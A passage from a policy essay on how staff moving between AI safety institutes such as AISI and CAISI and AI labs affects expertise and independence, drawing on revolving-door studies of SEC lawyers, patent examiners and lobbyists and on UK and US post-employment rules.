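A nonprofit that tests AI, such as METR, may resemble a rival law firm more than a lab does, because it competes with AISI for a lab's time before a release. A later study by Deepak Somaya and Seth Carnahan suggests how former employees could affect such competition. When a company hired a lawyer who had once worked for one of its law firm's competitors, the law firm lost about 11% of the company's patent work, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study: For a competitive edge, keep an eye on your competition’s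 ex-employees*. The firm lost very little if its own former lawyers also worked at the company.

By analogy, a lab with many former METR staff might give METR more of its time and AISI less. AISI would then benefit from having its own former testers at the lab, though mainly to offset the influence of METR's. The comparison is limited because a lab can give the same model to two testers, whereas a company gives each piece of legal work to one firm. For society as a whole, it also matters little which organisation does the testing, as long as someone does it well.

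Labs may be most interested in hiring the people AISI most needs to keep. *Talent Poaching and Job Rotation* (Battiston, Espinosa and Liu, 2025) uses personnel records from a security services company to show that as workers gained experience with a client, they became more productive there and more likely to be hired by that client. The company responded by moving workers between clients. AISI could likewise rotate testers among labs, so that nobody became both the only expert on one lab's models and the person that lab most wanted to hire. Testers would then know each lab's models less deeply, which may be too great a loss when the work takes months to learn.

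Research on employee moves does not yet offer a general rule for cases like this. Mawdsley and Somaya's 2016 review, *Employee Mobility and Organizational Outcomes*, found the field fragmented, with no theory to unite its results. Lawyers, chip designers and security workers each show one way departures can matter, and AI testers have something in common with all three.

### What the institute still loses

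Even a transfer within government means lost work for the institute. If, as in earlier examples, a post stays empty for four months and the new person then averages half speed for six, the institute loses the equivalent of seven months of work. With ten leavers, it loses 70 months, almost 6% of what 100 people do in a year. The three who went to other agencies account for 21 of those months. A count across government would show no loss of expertise for those three, but somebody still has to recruit and train their successors.

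The new agency may gain more than 21 months of useful work from them. To find out, the government would have to compare what the three people do now with what they would have done at the institute, and ministers rarely have that information when they approve a move. The agency that wants the expert also has little reason to check, because the institute has to find the replacement.

The more secret material an institute handles, the less of its expertise departing staff can pass on. A tester leaves with at least three kinds of knowledge: general skill, such as how to design a fair experiment; secrets that belong to a lab; and secrets that belong to the state. They can use the general skill anywhere, but they can't tell a new employer about a rival's unreleased model or an attack that the intelligence agencies fear.

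This weakens the comparison with Silicon Valley, where knowledge often spread because engineers talked to old friends. Corredoira and Rosenkopf quoted a chip company executive who said that everyone in the industry had worked together at some time. They also noted that employees who had signed confidentiality agreements could often build on what they knew without breaking them. An AI institute cannot rely on such informal conversations, because a former tester who tells friends how to get past the safeguards on a model that millions of people use could do much more harm than the loss of a patent. An institute that wants knowledge to flow back safely has to arrange it openly, through joint projects or secondments.

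The same restriction applies to people who arrive from labs. A researcher who returns to AISI after two years at Anthropic may know exactly why the company's models behave oddly in one test but be unable to explain it to colleagues, because some of what they learned there still belongs to Anthropic.

The most serious loss may come when a team becomes too small to do its job. Suppose testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes four people: a biologist, an engineer who can run the model, someone to design the experiment, and someone to judge the classified implications. A government with 12 such people, three of each kind, can form three teams if they all work at its institute. If it sends each group of three specialists in the same field to a different ministry, it still employs all 12 but has no team that can run the test. To run one, it would have to borrow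 people back from four ministries, each with its own deadlines.

Small losses can have the same effect by chance. Imagine an institute with 20 teams of five, each of which needs at least four people to work. If everyone has a 10% chance of leaving in a year and nobody replaces them, each team has about an 8% chance of losing two or more people, and one or two of the 20 teams will probably fall below four. If the chance of leaving doubles to 20%, each team's chance rises to 26%, and about five teams will probably fall below four, roughly three times as many.

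These figures assume that people leave independently. A lab that hires three colleagues together can close a team in a week, even if the institute keeps its other 97 experts. The risk is smaller if team members can do each other's jobs, or if the institute can merge two weakened teams. Letting a team move to another agency as a unit, as the Incubator for AI did, can also be worthwhile because its members can keep working together. An institute that can't prevent departures can at least record how many more people it could lose before it had to stop running each kind of test.

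## What happens when officials join the industry they oversaw

When a tester leaves AISI for Anthropic, the institute loses a member of staff. If the tester went easy on Anthropic's models in the hope of a job there, some of AISI's earlier findings are also unreliable. Economists use the term "revolving door" for movement in both directions between a public body and the industry it oversees. They have studied it mainly among financial regulators, patent examiners and lobbyists.

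Under the capture hypothesis, officials favour companies that might hire them. This does not require a secret deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, point out that an official may simply avoid annoying someone they are about to ask for a job. Under the schooling hypothesis, also called the human capital hypothesis, companies hire officials for what they know, so ambitious officials work harder to learn the field and show that they have mastered it. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a less flattering version of this hypothesis, in which officials favour complicated rules because knowing them is worth more to a future employer.

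For an AI institute, the capture hypothesis predicts that a tester who hopes to join a lab will find fewer flaws in that lab's models, describe them more mildly or give up sooner on a hard attack. The effect should be limited to labs where the tester might work, and strongest when those labs are hiring. The schooling hypothesis predicts that the same tester will find more flaws than colleagues do, including in models from the lab they hope to join. It also predicts some wasted effort, since testers may prefer an impressive attack to a dull but necessary check, or design tests so complicated that only former testers can interpret them.

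### Financial regulators who left

Most of the evidence for schooling comes from American finance. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. In a 2014 manuscript, they traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC. The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

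SEC lawyers who later joined any law firm recovered more money in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. The difference was clearer for those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. These lawyers' experience was the most useful to their new employers, and they had been the toughest enforcers. Lawyers whose later firms ranked at the 75th percentile for this defense work had won 28% higher damages than those whose firms were in the middle of the range. Their cases were also about 7% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and about 7% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

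These lawyers may have been more able rather than harder working, although the study allowed for their education and experience. There were also signs of capture, as some results were weaker for future specialists who worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or who joined firms with many former SEC lawyers. The study could not include companies that the SEC investigated but never charged, and dropping a case is probably the easiest favour to hide. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departures from the SEC inconclusive.

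Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 CVs from a professional networking site, covering people who had worked for federal or state banking regulators over some 25 years. They compared moves in and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. When enforcement was intense, more regulators left for the private sector, and even more people joined the regulators. Fewer should have left if regulators were trading leniency for jobs. They read this as support for schooling, but conceded that the test was somewhat naive. The number of actions in a state can rise even if a few examiners are protecting one bank.

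Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied American financial firms that recruited former regulators between 2001 and 2015. Their sample contained 994 listed firms, 31% of which had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by about 0.6% on average, relative to the industry.

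Investors might have expected favours or better management, and the price rise alone does not show which. But in the quarter after the hire, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average. Firms also reduced their borrowing relative to their size. These changes did not follow when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it. A journal summary of *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports little evidence of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. Because the study relied on public enforcement records, the summary concludes only that any favours were "not flagrant".

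### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence for capture comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about 1.02 million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Within each specialist unit, the office assigns applications roughly at random, so examiners could not favour a firm by choosing its easiest cases.

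Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms. The difference was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, and about 63% of all applications succeeded. Examiners also granted patents more readily to other firms in their future employer's postal district, where they might have looked for work. The gap in favour of the future employer averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth, a change that an examiner's fixed preference for one firm would not explain.

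The extra patents were probably worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and citations are a common but rough measure of a patent's importance. Yet the patents these examiners granted to everyone else received about 6% to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that examiners who leave may generally make better decisions, except about firms they hope to join.

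### Whether companies buy skill or contacts

Someone who leaves government may sell an employer knowledge, access to former colleagues, or both. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by studying lobbyists who had worked for a member of Congress. When a former boss leaves the Senate, one of the lobbyist's best contacts loses power, but the lobbyist's skill stays the same.

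Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 and found that lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator they had worked for left office. An earlier version of the study put the typical loss at about $182,000 a year. Revenue dropped within six months and did not recover. The study found no detectable loss for lobbyists whose former boss had sat on neither of the most powerful committees it examined.

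Skill does not explain all of the remaining 76% of revenue, because the study counted only the link to a former boss, and lobbyists know many other people in government. Still, the study is good evidence that contacts can be worth money apart from skill. A former official who advises a lab on Downing Street's thinking may resemble these lobbyists. A former tester whose job is to attack the lab's models has less use for contacts, except when the lab wants to know what AISI will try next.

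### Why the results differ

The SEC and patent results can both be right, partly because the main SEC result compared departing lawyers with those who stayed, while the patent study compared how the same examiner treated different firms. In the invented example below, one tester later joins Lab A, and the two models have the same number of flaws.

| | Flaws found in Lab A's model | Flaws found in Lab B's model | Average |
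|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who stay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tester who later joins Lab A | 11 | 14 | 12.5 |

On average, the tester who left looks 25% tougher than the others. But that tester found three fewer flaws at Lab A than at Lab B, while colleagues found the same number at both. Schooling could explain the high average, and capture could explain the shortfall at Lab A. An assessor who saw only the averages would miss the favour to Lab A.

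Patent examiners also have more opportunity to favor a future employer than SEC lawyers do. An examiner decides largely alone, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe supervisors' approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". SEC cases in the study had more than two lawyers on average, and a judge and the press could see the charges. A patent firm also benefits directly from an easy grant, whereas a firm that defends clients against the SEC may prefer to hire the SEC lawyer who gave it the most trouble.

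### A tester who cannot fine anyone

Neither AISI nor CAISI can fine a lab or block a release, so a single tester can do fewer favors for a future employer than an SEC lawyer or a patent examiner can. A lab's security team also has reason to want flaws found before release, because criminals may find them afterwards. A tester who wants a job on that team therefore has reason to try to break the lab's models, as the schooling hypothesis predicts.

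Credit rating agencies may be a closer comparison, since they publish an opinion and cannot punish anyone. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe research by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, which found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later worked for, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Similar research by Elisabeth Kempf found that such analysts were also more accurate overall. But rating agencies earn money from the companies they rate, whereas AISI depends on labs for access to models.

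That dependence may cause a bias that none of these methods would detect. If AISI could lose early access to the next model by writing a harsh report, every tester has a reason to be lenient, including those who plan to stay for 20 years. Comparing leavers with stayers would then show no difference, because both groups were equally lenient.

A favour can also be easier to hide in a test than in a court case, because a tester who never tries a certain attack leaves no record of the flaw it might have exposed. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies, The Indian Express reported, so outsiders often cannot check what a test left out. Working in teams reduces the risk, as does testing by a second organisation, which may find what the first one ignored.

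Institutes run too few tests for statistics to help much in detecting favours. Suppose a test finds ten flaws on average, with ordinary random variation, and one tester finds 15% fewer in a particular lab's models. To distinguish that shortfall from chance, an institute would need that tester to run more than 30 tests on the lab's models and as many on other labs' models. CAISI's entire staff had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. Institutes will have to prevent favours by arranging the work well, because they are unlikely to detect them afterwards.

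### Ties that arrive with new staff

Hiring from labs raises the same worry in reverse. A researcher who has just left OpenAI may still own its shares, have friends there or hope to go back. They may also share the company's view of which risks matter, and that is harder to declare on a form.

The evidence on people who move into government is thin. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who did not. They also mention older studies in which Federal Communications Commission members with industry experience voted in the industry's favor more often, but those results are hard to separate from the members' party politics.

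An official's shares are the simplest tie to industry to cut. In a New York Times interview carried by The Indian Express, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, confirmed that he had sold his Anthropic stake after joining and called the choice "expensive". He no longer profits when Anthropic's value rises, but he held the stake for some time after he joined, and selling it cannot remove any loyalty to people he once backed.

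The Commerce Department's decision in April 2026 to drop Collin Burns as CAISI's director is a different case. The Washington Post reported that the reason was his past job at Anthropic. That is the most likely explanation, but the department has not confirmed it, and Mitchell mentioned the administration's quarrel with Anthropic only as background.

If the Post was right, the White House's objection was probably political. Nobody has reported that Burns refused to sell shares or that he planned to go easy on his old employer. Officials can address an ordinary conflict of interest with steps such as selling their shares and staying out of decisions about the company, but Burns could not change where he had worked. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cited, so the government as a whole had not stopped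 dealing with the company.

Keeping recent hires away from their former employer's models protects independence but wastes knowledge. Suppose an institute has six people who can lead a cyber test, and three of them left the same lab within the past two years. If it bars those three from testing that lab's models, it loses half its possible leaders, including the ones who know the models best. As a compromise, they could advise the test team on how the lab builds its systems, while someone else chooses the attacks and signs the report.

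### The rules on leaving

Britain's Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs officials take after leaving government. They are meant to protect the government's integrity, particularly where a move creates a real or apparent conflict of interest. Gisela Stuart, the First Civil Service Commissioner, explained in *Advising on exits* that the rules apply to civil servants at all levels, but departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves.

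The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the new jobs of former ministers and senior officials until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. It had little power, and its former chair Eric Pickles told MPs that it was "dead in the water, next to useless", as Markson (2025) reported in *Revolving-doors shakeup*. Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards and officials to the Civil Service Commission, according to the government notice *ACOBA’s closure*.

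The Civil Service Commission advises only on applications from senior special advisers and the most senior officials, from director general upwards, according to its *Update on interim arrangements for applications under the Business Appointment Rules* (2025). It publishes its advice when the person takes up or announces the new job. The commission would advise on Oliver Ilott's case if he left the director general post he took after AISI. An ordinary AISI tester would apply to their department, now the Cabinet Office, and outsiders would probably never see the decision. From 2026 the commission also audits how departments handle these junior cases, which may at least show whether similar testers get similar decisions.

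More changes are likely. Ministers who seriously break the rules must now expect to be asked to repay their severance money, and the government has asked for a simpler process for low-risk jobs, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission to take on post-government jobs function from mid-September*. The Civil Service Commission began a review in April 2026, announced in *Advising on exits – improving the Business Appointments process* (2026), and asked the public for suggestions in June, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules* (2026).

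The following month, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a separate standards watchdog, called for stronger rules and said the Cabinet Office should explore sanctions for breaches (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office "should explore sanctions" for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). The Institute for Government linked reform to recruitment in *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*, calling new rules an important part of opening up the civil service.

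American rules focus on what former officials may do for their new employer. As deHaan and colleagues describe the SEC's rules, former employees may not appear before the agency, or help others to appear, on any matter they worked on "personally and substantially". For two years, they must file a statement when they represent someone there on other matters. Senior officials are also barred for one year from appearing before the SEC for clients, but can still advise colleagues behind the scenes, as the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, noted in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

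Federal criminal law sets similar limits on officials across the executive branch, including those at CAISI. It also generally bars officials from working on a matter that affects a company's finances while they are negotiating for a job there. This second rule is more useful for an AI institute, because a ban on appearing before one's old agency restricts a lawyer whose new job may consist of such appearances, but hardly affects an engineer who tests models inside a lab and never contacts CAISI.

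### The price of a waiting period

A waiting period makes a former official delay starting a new job. At an AI institute, it would mainly protect secrets. Someone who has tested an unreleased Google DeepMind model could do less damage by joining OpenAI six months later, because DeepMind might have released the model by then and the tester would not know its next one. A waiting period is less effective against capture, because a tester who favours a future employer does so before resigning. It makes a job at a lab slightly less attractive, but officials would still have a reason to seek one.

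The cost of making officials wait before joining a lab depends on who pays for the wait. A tester who earns £130,000 a year for eighteen months and then waits six months without pay averages £97,500 a year, less than AISI pays at Level 5. The tester also misses out on £130,000 from a lab that would have paid £260,000 a year. A foreign researcher on a sponsored visa might be unable to stay in Britain for six months without an employer. If the government kept paying salaries during the wait, ten leavers a year on £130,000 would cost it £650,000 before pensions. That is about 1% of AISI's £66 million budget, but the public would get no work for the money.

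An unpaid wait before joining industry would put off the people an institute most needs, because they have the best chance of a lab job afterwards. No study has measured this for AI testers, but researchers have warned of similar effects elsewhere. Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence of capture at the patent office, but still warned that restrictions could discourage talented people from joining it and reduce the effort of those who joined. Lucca and colleagues cautioned that limits on moving could worsen regulators' recruitment and retention, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. Retention had already fallen among banking regulators. Of those who started in 1988, 88% stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

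For most testers, an institute could get much of the protection of a paid waiting period in a way that costs less. It could require staff to report job talks with a lab as soon as they began, move them off that lab's models the same day, and have a colleague repeat some of their recent tests. This relies on honesty, and a tester can hope for a job without talking to anyone, but a waiting period does not solve that problem either. Paid waits of a few months would make sense for the few people who know the most valuable secrets of their new employer's rivals.

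### Reading a departure to a lab

A job offer from a lab is evidence that the departing official had current, valuable skills. The lab has tested candidates itself and is spending its own money, so its judgement may be more informative than a civil service grade. The offer is weaker evidence of technical skill if the new job is in policy or government relations, where the lab may want contacts. In either case, the offer suggests that the institute hired well but that its present staff are weaker for the loss, particularly if the lab chose the best member of the team.

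An official's move to a lab is weak evidence that they favoured it while in office. In a hypothetical institute with 100 testers, 10 go easy on a lab they want to join, and 6 of them get jobs there. Of the other 90, 18 also join labs. Knowing that a tester moved therefore raises the probability that they had gone easy on their future employer from 10% to 25% (6 of 24), but three-quarters of those who moved did nothing wrong. The probability would be lower if a larger share of testers were honest.

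Even so, 25% is high enough to justify checking the leaver's last few tests of that lab's models, starting with attacks they decided not to try. Their tests of other labs' models need less attention, because examiners in the patent study were lenient mainly toward firms where they might work. The check would take a colleague some days and also show whether anyone still at the institute can do the leaver's job.

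A series of departures is harder to interpret. More banking regulators left when enforcement was most intense, so a rise in moves to labs might follow an institute's best year of work. It would be more worrying if most leavers went to one lab and the institute's reports on that lab became milder than those of outside testers. An assessor can check for this only if the institute records where people go and which labs' models they tested in their last year.
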